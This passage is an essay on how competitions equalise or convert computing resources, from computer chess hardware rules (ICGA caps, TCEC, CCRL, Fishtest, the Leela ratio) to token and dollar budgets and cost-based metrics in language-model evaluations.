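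The cluster may still have mattered the year before. In a post quoted in the thread *Leveling The Playing Feild*, Cimiotti estimated that Rybka was 80 to 90 Elo points stronger on his five-computer cluster than on the fastest of those computers alone. Against evenly matched opponents, that is worth about one extra point in nine games, and Rybka had finished one point ahead of HIARCS in Beijing. Hyatt thought the estimate was much too high, because the engine's output suggested to him that the cluster divided the search in a crude way, which could make the search at most 1.5 times faster.

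Hyatt had also predicted, according to bob and diep's thread, that active competitors would go to the open event and the capped title would fade. That did not happen in 2009, when the capped championship drew ten programs and the open event drew six, all of which also entered the championship. The Rybka team thought this was because the championship title was more prestigious.

### The survey and the two titles

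The players discussed the rule in Pamplona, and H. G. Muller, who wrote Joker, summarised the arguments. Supporters of a limit feared that amateurs would stay away, since perhaps two or three entrants could afford clusters of more than 1,000 processors. They also thought that programmers should work on improving engines on one computer, because better cluster code would not help most users. Opponents replied that the ability to use a cluster was a major innovation and deserved a reward. The players also discussed whether any limit should be four cores rather than eight, since four-core machines were by then nearly standard in the consumer market.

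The ICGA then asked every team that had competed since 2004 to rank three options. Levy's summary, which Coulom posted in *Announcement ICGA Events 2010*, gives the first choices of the 20 teams that stated one clearly:

| Rule | First choices |
|---|---|
| No limit on hardware | 10 |
| Uniform platform | 6 |
| Eight-core limit | 4 |

Levy had written in 2008 that most competing programmers wanted the cap. Only four of these 20 teams ranked it first, although six others wanted a uniform platform. The remaining ten wanted no limit. The summary omits the teams' second choices, but if all four supporters of the cap preferred a uniform platform to no limit, those two options would have tied at ten votes each.

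The survey also reached only recent entrants. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the author of Deep Sjeng, had warned in the thread *The Fate of Future WCCC's* that some programmers might have stopped playing because they disliked decisions such as the eight-core rule. Another poster, BubbaTough, wanted entrants in CCT, an online tournament, to have a vote because they might come to the championship if its rules suited them.

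In September 2009, the ICGA settled on two titles. From 2010, the World Computer Chess Championship would again have no hardware limit, and a new World Chess Software Championship would use identical computers lent by the host. Ed Schröder had suggested almost the same thing in December 2008. In his reply to Levy's original announcement, he said the ICGA could hold a second championship on equal machines at the same time.

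ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010) let teams enter both the open championship and a new equal-hardware event for one fee. The new event matched the number of cores, processor speed and memory as closely as possible, but it also gave each side less time: 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, against 1 hour 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move in the open championship. A program that did better in the open championship might have benefited from a bigger machine or from the longer time control, and an observer could not tell which from the two results alone.

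The first software championship ran on four-core Intel Xeons at 2.66 GHz, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCSC 2010* page. Shredder won, half a point ahead of Rondo. Rondo and Thinker now share the 2010 open title, again because the ICGA disqualified Rybka.

Neither hardware rule seems to have changed the number of entrants much. The championship had ten in 2008 with open hardware, ten in 2009 under the cap and ten in 2010 after the cap ended, while the new software event had nine, according to ICGA's *Kanazawa 2010* (2010). The comparison is rough because other things also changed. For example, the 2010 event was in Japan, and the ICGA offered ten travel subsidies of €1,000 each.

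### Contests on supplied machines

The software championship revived the idea of running every program on identical machines, which Don Beal had tried at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London. In his 1992 announcement, *computer chess tournament*, Beal promised that the machines would have the same clock speed and operating system. Entrants sent in their programs and did not have to attend, because the organisers started each game and software passed the moves between the computers.

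Beal held two divisions, which made some allowance for programs written for different processors. One ran finished programs on PCs with Intel 386 processors. The other took source code written in C and compiled it for a different type of computer, using the same compiler for every entry so that all programs were translated into machine code in the same way.

Each division attracted five entrants. GNU Chess, a free program whose source code anyone could study, won the C division with 7.5 points out of 8, two points ahead of Jonathan Schaeffer's Phoenix, a former contender for the world title. In his report on the *QMW Uniform-Platform Autoplay Computer-Chess Tournament*, Beal found this somewhat surprising but warned against hasty conclusions from so small a field. The contest ran three times in the early 1990s.

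A uniform contest also measures performance on one particular machine, which may be whatever a sponsor has available. The 2015 software championship used four-core Intel i7 processors. *WCSC 2019* reports that the sponsor in 2019 provided Lenovo computers with a 1.1 GHz Pentium Silver chip, though the time control was still 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The engine that does best on such a slow machine may not do best on a fast one.

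Supplied machines make cheating easier to control. ICGA's *21st World Computer Chess Championship (Software)* states that the 2015 computers had no internet access, so a program could not secretly consult a larger computer. Even Diepeveen, who opposed hardware limits, wrote in the thread *ICGA WCCC prospects* that the only way to enforce a limit was to put machines with no internet connection in the playing hall.

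Uniform hardware rules do not equalise preparation. Hyatt pointed out that a company could still run a large cluster day and night to prepare its opening book.

TCEC avoided several of the problems that Beal and the ICGA had faced. Entrants did not have to travel, and the two finalists in its tenth season played 100 games on identical hardware. They played each opening twice, with colours reversed, so that neither gained an advantage from being assigned the better side. ChessBase's *Thoresen Chess Engines Competition* reported that many fans saw TCEC as the real world championship, partly because of the identical hardware and partly because it admitted strong programs that were missing from ICGA events. This is good evidence against Hyatt's view that programmers and spectators would not care about a uniform-platform contest. TCEC has since added a separate server for engines that need graphics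 processors, so its entrants no longer all share one machine.

Keeping hardware the same from year to year also makes changes in the rankings easier to interpret, even when entrants use different machines. Chess.com's engine contest has for years given conventional engines two AMD EPYC processors and neural-network engines two Nvidia A100 graphics cards. Andrew Grant, an engine programmer, argued in the thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) that this lets observers attribute such changes to software. Leela Chess Zero, the best-known neural-network engine, had fallen from contending for first place to about fifth in games of 10 minutes plus 3 seconds per move.

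Grant's inference is sound for changes over time on this pair of machines, because its rivals had no newer hardware that could explain that fall. But results from these fixed machines don't show whether Leela or Stockfish is the better program, because nobody has established that two A100s are a fair match for two EPYCs. They also can't show gains that depend on newer graphics cards.

### Fixed token budgets

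Giving every language model the same token budget is much like giving every competitor the same computer. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per cyber task is a useful example because AISI has since tested models with far larger budgets.

Equal budgets make comparisons easier to interpret. If one model gets 2.5 million tokens and another gets 50 million, the second may score higher only because it had more tokens to work with. A fixed cap also helps with comparisons over time, as Chess.com's machines do. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though average scores rose. An evaluator who had changed the budget between models could not tell whether such a decline came from the model or the budget.

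A low cap also shows what a user can do cheaply. Suppose a million tokens cost $5. An attempt under AISI's cap would then cost at most $12.50, while an attempt with 50 million tokens could cost $250. If a model can complete a dangerous task for $12.50, almost anyone who can use the model could afford many attempts, even with little money.

Levy promised to review the eight-core limit every year, and a token cap may need similar review. If tokens become cheaper, 2.5 million of them will cost less, and a cap meant to reflect an ordinary user's budget will have to rise. But raising it breaks the comparison with earlier results unless the evaluator tests the older models again. Retesting costs money, and it is impossible if a model was available to outsiders only through its developer's servers and has since been withdrawn.

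A cap can also keep a test useful for longer. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a test, it is saturated and can no longer separate them. On AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, the latest models were still reaching higher scores at budgets above 100 million tokens. At 2.5 million, more of those tasks remain unsolved, which leaves room for later models to improve. But a capped score partly measures how few tokens a model needs, so two models that could both finish a task eventually will get different results if only one can finish it within the cap. A customer paying by the token may care about that difference, but it matters less to a government worried about a well-funded attacker.

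Tokens are also an imperfect unit, as cores were. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text. Larger models also do more computation per token, so a developer could gain an advantage under a token cap by using a larger model, much as Rybka's team responded to the core limit by buying faster cores. A limit in dollars would discourage this, but the result would change whenever a company changed its prices.

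### The tasks a token cap cuts off

The most serious objection to AISI's old cap is that it was much stricter for some tasks than for others. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens is far more than enough for work that takes a person a minute but may run out on work that takes an hour or more. Evaluators often most want to know about the longest tasks, and cutting these off also lowers a model's measured time horizon.

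Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, all of these tasks would have looked beyond any model. Missing them may change an average score only slightly, but it matters much more if the evaluator wants to know the hardest task a model can complete.

Software engineering benchmarks also show gains. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, scores were still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A cap lowers scores less on tests where the agent gets little feedback, such as HealthBench.

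An evaluator could fix part of this problem and still treat all models equally, by giving every model the same budget on a particular task but allowing more for longer tasks. AISI estimates that the tokens required grow roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If an hour-long task gets 5 million tokens, a 20-hour task would then need between

5 million × 20^0.7 ≈ 41 million

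and 100 million. The Last Ones, a task of about that length, needed at least 30 million, so budgets in this range would have given a capable model a reasonable chance. The estimate comes only from cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. An evaluator who gives every model the same budget, set above this minimum, is less likely to mistake running out of tokens for a lack of ability. The minimum may rise with each generation, though, because AISI found that newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones.

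Levy's reason for exempting Go suggests that a hardware cap is more useful once programs can already do the task. No program had yet beaten a human champion, and the ICGA wanted to see whether one could, which a cap would have made harder. An evaluator looking for the first model that can carry out a dangerous attack is in a similar position. Once several models can do it, a fixed budget shows which of them can do it with little compute.

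## The case for converting different machines to a common unit

An organiser can let entrants use their own computers and correct for the differences, instead of giving everyone the same machine. Tony Marsland, whose program AWIT played in the early tournaments, suggested handicapping programs according to the power of their hardware. Levy wrote in 2008 that he had never favoured the idea because he thought nobody could do it fairly.

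In Levy's view, handicapping lost its appeal after the 1981 ACM Computer Chess Championship in Los Angeles. His London team entered Philidor on an Osborne 1, an early portable computer with a Z80 processor. Philidor beat AWIT, which ran on an Amdahl mainframe, finished well ahead of it, and tied for fifth place with Duchess.

That result is weak evidence against handicapping. It shows that a good program can win on a much slower machine, which supporters of a handicap could accept. A handicap would have helped Philidor even more. Levy's point about fairness is harder to answer, because an organiser would have had to decide how many times faster an Amdahl was than a Z80 at chess. Programmers at the time often wrote for one kind of processor, so nobody could simply run both programs on both machines and compare the results.

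An organiser could apply a handicap to the clock or to the result. Adjusting the clock requires only the ratio of the two machines' speeds, so a machine four times as fast gets a quarter of the time. Adjusting the result also requires knowing how many rating points the extra speed is worth, which varies with the engine and the time control. Engine testers who convert between machines therefore usually adjust the clock.

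### Reference machines

CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines on their own computers, has to combine games from many different processors. It does so by naming a reference machine. Each tester runs the same benchmark program, measures its speed in nodes per second, and sets the clock to

local time = reference time × (reference machine's speed / local machine's speed)

In 2020, CCRL's reference machine was an Intel i7-4770K and its benchmark was Stockfish 10 (Banks, 2020, *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*). The group's blitz list was moving to a time control of two minutes plus one second per move on that processor (Ferdy, *CCRL Blitz conditions*).

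Speeds given in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* show what this means on a faster machine. The i7-4770K searches about 9.2 million nodes per second, and an AMD 5950X about 78 million. Over 40 moves, the blitz time control allows 160 seconds, or 4 seconds per move, enough for 36.8 million nodes. On the AMD machine, the equivalent is

160 × 9.2 / 78 ≈ 18.9 seconds

for the 40 moves, or about 14 seconds plus 0.12 seconds per move. Both machines then search the same number of nodes. The AMD figure uses all 16 of its cores, though, and a parallel search repeats some work, so its nodes are worth slightly less. A tester can avoid most of this error by using the same number of cores on both machines.

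CCRL's testers used the reference processor to calibrate their various computers and did not play every game on it. Banks (2020) explained this in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (8th February 2020)*, after CCRL adopted the newer reference processor. He was replying to a reader who thought Stockfish 10 on four cores, still rated 3465, should be at 3500 to 3550 on such a strong machine. Only the names of the lists had changed. The slower list went from 40 minutes for 40 moves to 15 minutes, so the faster reference machine had less time to do about the same work.

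The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) instead tests engines on a few standard machines and gives the same engine a separate rating on each. To tie the scale to human chess, SSDF used several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people.

These separate ratings show how much a particular engine gains from a better machine. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), Booot 6.5 has 3359 points on an Intel Q6600 and 3432 on an AMD 1800X, a difference of 73. On an earlier list, Stockfish 8 gained only 14 points from the same change. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 50 points, so luck could explain why one engine gained more than the other. But an organiser who wanted to handicap results would need to know whether to deduct 73 points or 14, and hundreds of games were not enough to determine this.

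The machines differ in more than processor speed. The Q6600 has four cores, 2 GB of memory and endgame tablebases on a hard disk, while the 1800X has eight cores, 16 GB and tablebases on a faster solid-state drive (SSDF, 2019). A rating for each machine includes all these effects, but CCRL's speed adjustment corrects only for the processor.

### How Fishtest adjusts the clock

Stockfish's developers test almost every proposed change on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. A short test gives each engine 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and a long one gives 60 seconds plus 0.6. Each volunteer's computer runs a benchmark before playing, and the software compares the result with a reference speed to give slower computers more time and faster ones less.

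Other engine developers have copied this method. OpenBench, a similar testing system, takes its test modes from Fishtest and recommends the same reference speed as Stockfish, so that a time control allows the same amount of computation on any volunteer's processor. In *What is the fastest time control that developers use*, a thread started by Blass (2024), Andrew Grant said that a test at 8+0.08 on one thread of a Ryzen 3700X would be more like 3+0.03 on a core of the newer Ryzen 7950X, which implies that the newer core is about 2.7 times as fast.

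Fishtest can also replace seconds with nodes. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a setting that budgets 600 nodes for each millisecond on the clock, to remove the noise from inconsistent hardware speeds. The developers treat 160+1.6 under this setting as equivalent to an ordinary 60+0.6 game. The starting time is then worth

160 seconds × 600,000 nodes per second = 96 million nodes

which an ordinary machine would search in 60 seconds at 1.6 million nodes per second.

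A serious drawback of testing software with a node budget is that the results don't reflect changes in speed. If a programmer makes the evaluation more accurate but halves the engine's speed, a test with equal nodes shows only the effect of the better evaluation. The Stockfish project therefore recommends node budgets only for changes that are unlikely to affect speed much.

The clock adjustment works well on Fishtest partly because both versions of the engine play on the same computer. If the benchmark misjudges that computer's speed, both players get a slightly longer or shorter game. In a tournament handicapped as Marsland proposed, each opponent would have its own machine, so an error in measuring one machine would affect only one player. According to the Stockfish project, a 1% increase in speed is worth about 2.1 Elo points at the short time control and 1.4 at the long one. A 5% error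 affecting only one player could therefore shift the result by about 10 points at the short time control.

For this to work, volunteers have to run both sides on equal hardware. An Intel i9-12900K has eight fast cores and eight slow ones, and a match between a fast core and a slow one would be a poor test of the software. Stockfish's *Running the worker* tells volunteers to play each set of games on identical cores. Fishtest also shows how far each computer's results deviate from the average and marks unusually large deviations in yellow or red.

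### When one speed figure is not enough

Even between ordinary processors, the difference in speed can depend on the program. Grant ran into this problem when he added a second computer to his tests. In *Testing using many computers and architectures*, he explained that he was scaling the clock with a benchmark of his engine, Ethereal, but testing it against other engines. An opponent might run relatively fast on an Intel chip and relatively slowly on an AMD one. A clock adjusted for Ethereal would then be wrong for the opponent, so each engine might need its own benchmark.

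Robert Hyatt thought this was a minor problem. He had adjusted time controls for several kinds of processor for years, playing 30,000 games per test, and the results varied no more than between two matches on the same hardware. He suggested always assigning the same games and opponents to the same machine. This makes results more consistent between tests, but it doesn't remove the bias if one engine suits the chosen machine better.

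Stockfish's developers see such a bias when they compare current versions with Stockfish 11, the last release before they added a neural network. Some processors have AVX-512 instructions, which carry out many calculations at once and speed up the neural network more than the older handwritten evaluation. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the measured improvement is therefore larger when many volunteers have such processors. Adjusting a shared clock cannot fix this, because the ratio between the two versions' speeds varies from machine to machine.

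### The Leela ratio

The problem is much larger when comparing conventional processors with graphics processors. Leela Chess Zero judges each position with a large neural network, and a graphics processor can do this arithmetic on thousands of small cores at once. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish but uses much more computation on each. Letting both examine the same number of positions would therefore give Leela far more computation, while running both on the same processor would leave one of them on unsuitable hardware.

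Dietrich Kappe, an engine programmer, proposed a conversion based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat Stockfish 8 in 2017. AlphaZero had searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, or 875 times as many. Kappe defined this as a ratio of 1:

Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's nodes per second / Stockfish's nodes per second)

The ratio is 1 when Leela searches 40,000 nodes per second and Stockfish searches 35 million, and it rises to 20 if Stockfish instead runs on a single core at 1.75 million.

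Kappe wanted to discourage the second kind of match. In *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, a thread started by corres (2019), he recalled people excitedly reporting that Leela on a good graphics card had crushed Stockfish on one processor. He wrote that his formula "wasn't terribly precise" but countered "ridiculous testing conditions". By 2019 he regretted the name and considered the measure naive and outdated, although he still thought testers needed some way to compare the two kinds of hardware.

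TCEC faced the same question in 2018, when it first admitted neural-network engines. It gave conventional engines a 44-core machine and neural-network engines two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 13* described the cards as having about 35% of AlphaZero's power, measured in nodes per second. That would be about 28,000 nodes per second. If Stockfish ran as fast as it had against AlphaZero, the Leela ratio would be 0.35.

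A ratio of 1 means that the relative speeds match those in the AlphaZero contest. It doesn't show that those speeds were fair, and critics disputed the contest's conditions. Grant called the ratio useful for naively comparing test setups but useless for deciding what is balanced. Kai Laskos pointed out that the ratio also changes with the time control. On the same graphics card, it is smaller in a game of one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move than in one of an hour plus 36 seconds per move.

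A software change can also alter the ratio, even on the same hardware. Stockfish's switch to a neural network roughly halved its nodes per second. Against the same Leela on the same machines, this would have roughly doubled the ratio, so Leela would have appeared to gain a hardware advantage when Stockfish had actually improved.

Another participant wanted to compare the total cost of each computer instead. Leela needs an expensive graphics card but can use a cheap processor and motherboard, while Stockfish needs the opposite. Comparing total cost would reflect what a buyer pays, but prices vary, so the same two computers could count as equal in one country or year and unequal in another.

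### TCEC's hardware since 2025

In 2025, TCEC moved to new hardware, with a separate machine for each kind of engine. The conventional engines use two AMD EPYC 9754 processors, which together can run 512 threads, and the neural-network engines use eight Nvidia RTX 5090 cards. Chessdom puts the cards' total at about 174,080 graphics cores and 3,600 watts.

In February 2026, Schröder asked on TalkChess whether the hardware was fair to Leela, which had lost the last six TCEC finals to Stockfish. Vincent Lejeune replied that giving Leela 174,080 cores against Stockfish's 512 threads was unfair to Stockfish. Schröder objected that the two kinds of core are not comparable, and Lejeune answered that he was only applying Schröder's own argument.

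Jonathan Rosenthal compared the power and price of the hardware. He gave the two EPYC processors a combined rating of 720 watts and the graphics cards 4,600 watts, which is 1,000 watts more than Chessdom's figure for the cards. He wrote that refurbished processors cost around $5,000 and new graphics cards about $2,500 each. He didn't say whether the $5,000 was for one processor or both, so the table shows both possibilities.

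| Unit | Conventional engines | Neural-network engines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor threads or graphics cores | 512 | about 174,080 | 340 |
| Power, using Chessdom's figure for the cards | 720 W | 3,600 W | 5.0 |
| Power, using Rosenthal's figure for the cards | 720 W | 4,600 W | 6.4 |
| Price, if $5,000 buys both processors | $5,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Price, if $5,000 buys one processor | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 |

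The neural-network engines have more hardware by every measure in the table, even without counting the two conventional processors in their machine. But their advantage ranges from 2 to 340 times, depending on the unit. The ratio of 340 is the least useful, because a graphics core is much simpler than a processor core and can't do the same work alone.

The choice of unit also affects whether the 2025 upgrade appears to have favoured one side. The conventional engines' total thread count rose by a factor of 4.9, from 104. For the neural-network engines, which had previously used two Nvidia A100 cards, the number of graphics cores rose by a factor of 12.6, power by 7.2, tensor cores (which handle the matrix arithmetic in neural networks) by 6.3, and memory by only 3.2. Someone could therefore cite correct figures to describe the upgrade as either a large relative gain for Leela or roughly even.

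Core counts can mislead even when both machines use conventional processors. TCEC went from 88 cores to 52 of a newer design between Seasons 21 and 22, according to John Kominek's list in Domagała's thread *TCEC S24 hardware ?*. The drop in cores alone doesn't show how much faster or slower the engines became.

The exact ratio may not matter for the dispute about Leela. Rosenthal called the comparison "apples to oranges", but he could think of no measure by which the hardware favoured conventional engines, and neither could Grant. If Leela had the better hardware by every plausible measure, hardware is unlikely to explain its defeats. This doesn't show how much stronger Stockfish's software is. Another poster asked whether Leela plays better on eight cards than on two or four, and nobody in the discussion had an answer. If the additional cards help little, Leela's effective hardware advantage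 is smaller than their power and price suggest.

### Tokens, dollars and hours

Language-model evaluations need a common unit too. METR points out that comparing an agent's resource use with a human's requires measuring both in the same unit or converting them to one, such as dollars. People don't use tokens, but an evaluator can compare the cost of running a model with a worker's wages.

Token counts depend on what the evaluator includes. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose that it takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final history contains 200,000 tokens, but the model has read

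2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million

tokens along the way. Providers often charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, and more for text it writes than for text it reads. Two agents with the same total can therefore have very different bills, even if they use the same model.

Reporting cost in dollars lets readers compare models whose tokens differ in size and price. It also shows what a customer or an attacker would have to pay. But a price reflects business decisions as well as computation. A company can sell a new model at a loss to attract customers, or keep the price of an old one high after its own costs have fallen.

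The cost also depends on batching, or running many requests through the same chips at once. Larger batches spread the work of loading the model's parameters over more requests, but each user may have to wait longer. Several developers have offered a 50% discount to customers willing to wait hours. A test that normally costs $1,000 would then cost $500, even though the model and its answers would be the same.

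Elapsed time is useful when there is a deadline, for example if an attacker has to finish before defenders notice. But it doesn't account for parallel work. In an hour, 100 agents working side by side use about 100 times as much computation as one agent. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

Counting arithmetic operations would avoid some of these problems, since it measures the computation itself. But an outsider would need to know the model's size and design, which leading developers rarely disclose. Dollars are often the best unit available for comparing models from different companies, provided the evaluator also reports the token counts and prices used, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

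### ARC Prize and the cost of o3

ARC Prize's public leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per task in dollars. The cost axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the cost by the same amount. The plot makes it easy to see when a system scores higher only because it cost far more to run.

OpenAI's o3 made clear how hard it is to put a price on computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. The preview scored 75.7% in a lower-compute configuration and 87.5% in one that used about 172 times as much compute. The higher-compute run used about 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks, or 57 million per task.

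OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so the estimated cost depended on which existing model seemed comparable. At the $60 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for its earlier model o1, each task would have cost about $3,400. In April 2025, ARC Prize decided that the more expensive o1-pro was a better comparison. At its price of $600 per million tokens, each task would have cost about $34,000. By December 2025, ARC Prize was using an estimate of about $4,500 for the same answers and the same number of tokens.

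That month, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same test for $11.64 per task. This was about 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview using the $4,500 estimate, or about 2,900 times cheaper using the estimate based on o1-pro. Costs clearly fell a great deal in a year, but the exact rate depends heavily on the price assumed for the o3 preview, which no customer ever paid. Developers have since competed on harder tests in the series, such as ARC-AGI-2.

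### Cost-of-pass

A cost per attempt is hard to interpret when models succeed at different rates. Erol and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that combines the two, which METR includes in its review of capability metrics. Cost-of-pass is

cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

This equals the expected cost of getting a correct answer if the user keeps trying and each attempt is independent.

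Suppose one model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.30 and succeeds 10% of the time. The first has a cost-of-pass of $2.50 and the second $3.00. The second model costs less than a sixth as much per attempt, but a user should expect to pay more for a correct answer from it.

This assumes that checking an answer costs nothing. If each attempt takes $1 of a person's time to check, the costs rise to $3.75 and $13.00. Cheap, unreliable models are therefore much more attractive when software can check the answer, as it can with many programming tasks.

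The assumption of independent attempts can also fail. The second model might succeed on a tenth of its attempts at every task, or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest. Either way, its average success rate would be 10%, but in the second case retrying would never solve the remaining tasks. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating cost-of-pass separately for each problem.

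They also compare models with human experts. The "frontier cost-of-pass" for a problem is the cost of solving it with the cheapest option, whether a model or an expert. If an expert can reliably solve a problem for $50, the expert is cheaper than a model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, which has a cost-of-pass of $200. If the model succeeded 10% of the time, its cost-of-pass would fall to $20. The average over many problems is the cost per problem when each one goes to whoever can solve it most cheaply.

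AISI's test on the Zero Energy network gives a rough real example of cost-of-pass. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the cost-of-pass for each is close to its median cost per run, which was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older model therefore cost about 2.6 times as much per success. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it has no finite estimate.

Such a cost ratio applies only to the task or score at which it was measured. METR notes that the cost of an agent relative to a human is the same at every score only if their curves have the same shape and differ by a constant factor in cost. If one system needs half as much money as another at every score, an evaluator can convert the cheaper system's budget to the other's by doubling it. Two ordinary processors running the same engine differ by a nearly constant factor, so CCRL and Fishtest can use a single speed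 ratio.

Successive language models often don't differ in this way. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens on the same tasks. A new model might therefore cost half as much as an old one on an easy task and a hundredth as much on a harder one, and it might also solve some tasks that the old model would almost never solve at any price.

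## The case for reporting a curve instead of a number

No single conversion factor holds for every task, so an evaluator can publish scores at many budgets instead of looking for the right one. These scores form a capability curve, a graph of a system's score against the compute or money used. AISI treats the whole curve as the model's capability. If the curve was still rising when the evaluation stopped, the final score is only a lower bound.

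Brown also argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety. In his example, GPT-5.5 looked little better than GPT-5.4 when each ran at its maximum setting, but it was much better when both used the same number of tokens. Both findings can be true because a maximum setting doesn't fix how many tokens a model uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the newer model beat GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens, a difference in token use that the maximum scores alone don't show.

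In this case, a curve makes a model from Brown's own employer look better. But the same graph would help any competitor whose model needed fewer tokens, and it would show when a model reached a high score only by using far more.

### Buying accuracy with retries

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about finding good ideas, because developers can often raise accuracy just by letting a model try again. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, solved almost no problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

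The researchers tested the point on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, used elaborate methods to debug failed code, search for alternatives or reflect on mistakes. They compared these agents with much simpler strategies. One, called warming, ran GPT-4 up to five times and made its output a little more random after each failure. Warming was about as accurate as the best published agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS over 50 times more.

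Developers had therefore credited their designs with gains that might have come from the extra attempts. But HumanEval is fairly easy, and Kapoor and colleagues accepted that the elaborate methods might help on harder problems.

One recommendation is to plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, the systems that no other system beats on both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did this for a range of agent benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. For any model off the frontier, a buyer could get higher accuracy at the same cost by choosing another model or by dividing the tasks between two.

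### Two invented agents

In July 2026, METR reviewed the ways to turn such curves into numbers. Different methods can rank the same systems differently. As an example with invented figures, suppose that two agents and a human expert attempt the same set of tasks, and an evaluator records the percentage each completes at four levels of spending per task.

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B | Human |
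|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 54 | 60 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 54 | 78 | 90 |

Agent A scores well on a small budget and then stops improving, while Agent B starts badly but makes good use of a larger budget. We assume the human costs $100 an hour and that scores between the listed budgets lie on a straight line when plotted against spending on a logarithmic axis.

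Below, s(x) is an agent's score after spending x, and h(x) is the human's. The inverse functions s⁻¹(y) and h⁻¹(y) give the least that the agent and the human must spend to score y.

### Metrics based on the agent alone

Most evaluations report the **score at a fixed expenditure**,

s(x₀)

where x₀ is the chosen budget. This works well if every system stops improving at a low budget. Otherwise, the choice of x₀ can decide the ranking. Agent A wins by 20 points at $100 and loses by 24 at $10,000.

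An evaluator can instead raise the budget until extra spending adds almost nothing, and report the **score at a practical plateau**. This requires a definition of "almost nothing". McFadyen and colleagues compared the score y at their token cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counted as weak if g was below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. Agent A plateaus at 54. Agent B is still gaining 18 points per tenfold increase at $10,000, so it has no plateau in the table and its 78 is only a lower bound.

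The **expenditure at a fixed score** turns the question around and asks how much an agent must spend to reach a target y₀:

s⁻¹(y₀)

Agent A reaches 50 for $100. Agent B reaches it for about $460, which is two-thirds of the way from $100 to $1,000 on a logarithmic scale. If the target is 60, Agent B needs $1,000 and Agent A never reaches it, so Agent A has no finite cost to report.

*Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking* argues that the amount of computation needed to reach a target is the only performance measure with a generic quantitative meaning. Twice the computation means the same thing on any test, while a score of 60 need not represent twice the ability of a score of 30. This is a good reason to compare systems by computation when both can reach the target. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), however, describes a fixed budget and a fixed target as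 two cuts through the same graph, each justified in its own way, and says the choice depends on the application.

**Returns to expenditure** measure how steep the curve is. If the score rises by a constant number of points each time spending grows tenfold, the natural measure is

s(10x) − s(x)

If spending and score instead follow a power law, the evaluator can report an elasticity, which is the change in log s divided by the change in log x. Agent B's score doubles between $100 and $1,000, so its elasticity over that range is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A slope shows whether more money would help, but not how good the agent is, because a weak agent can have a steep curve. A single slope also fails as a summary when the slope keeps changing, as it does for Agent B, which gains 20 points from the first tenfold increase in spending, 30 from the next and 18 from the last.

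To combine score and cost, an evaluator has to decide how much a better score is worth. METR writes this as a utility function U(s, x), and defines the **expenditure-adjusted score** ŝ by

U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s(x), x)

In other words, ŝ is the score at which a free system would be exactly as useful as this agent at its best budget. If each completed task is worth V dollars and scores are percentages, the formula becomes

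ŝ = max (s(x) − 100x/V)

Suppose a completed task is worth $2,000 and the user can choose any budget in the table. Both agents do best at $100, where the cost equals five points, so Agent A scores 45 and Agent B scores 25. If a completed task is worth $100,000, Agent B does best at $10,000 and scores 68, compared with 53 for Agent A. No single value of V is correct for all users.

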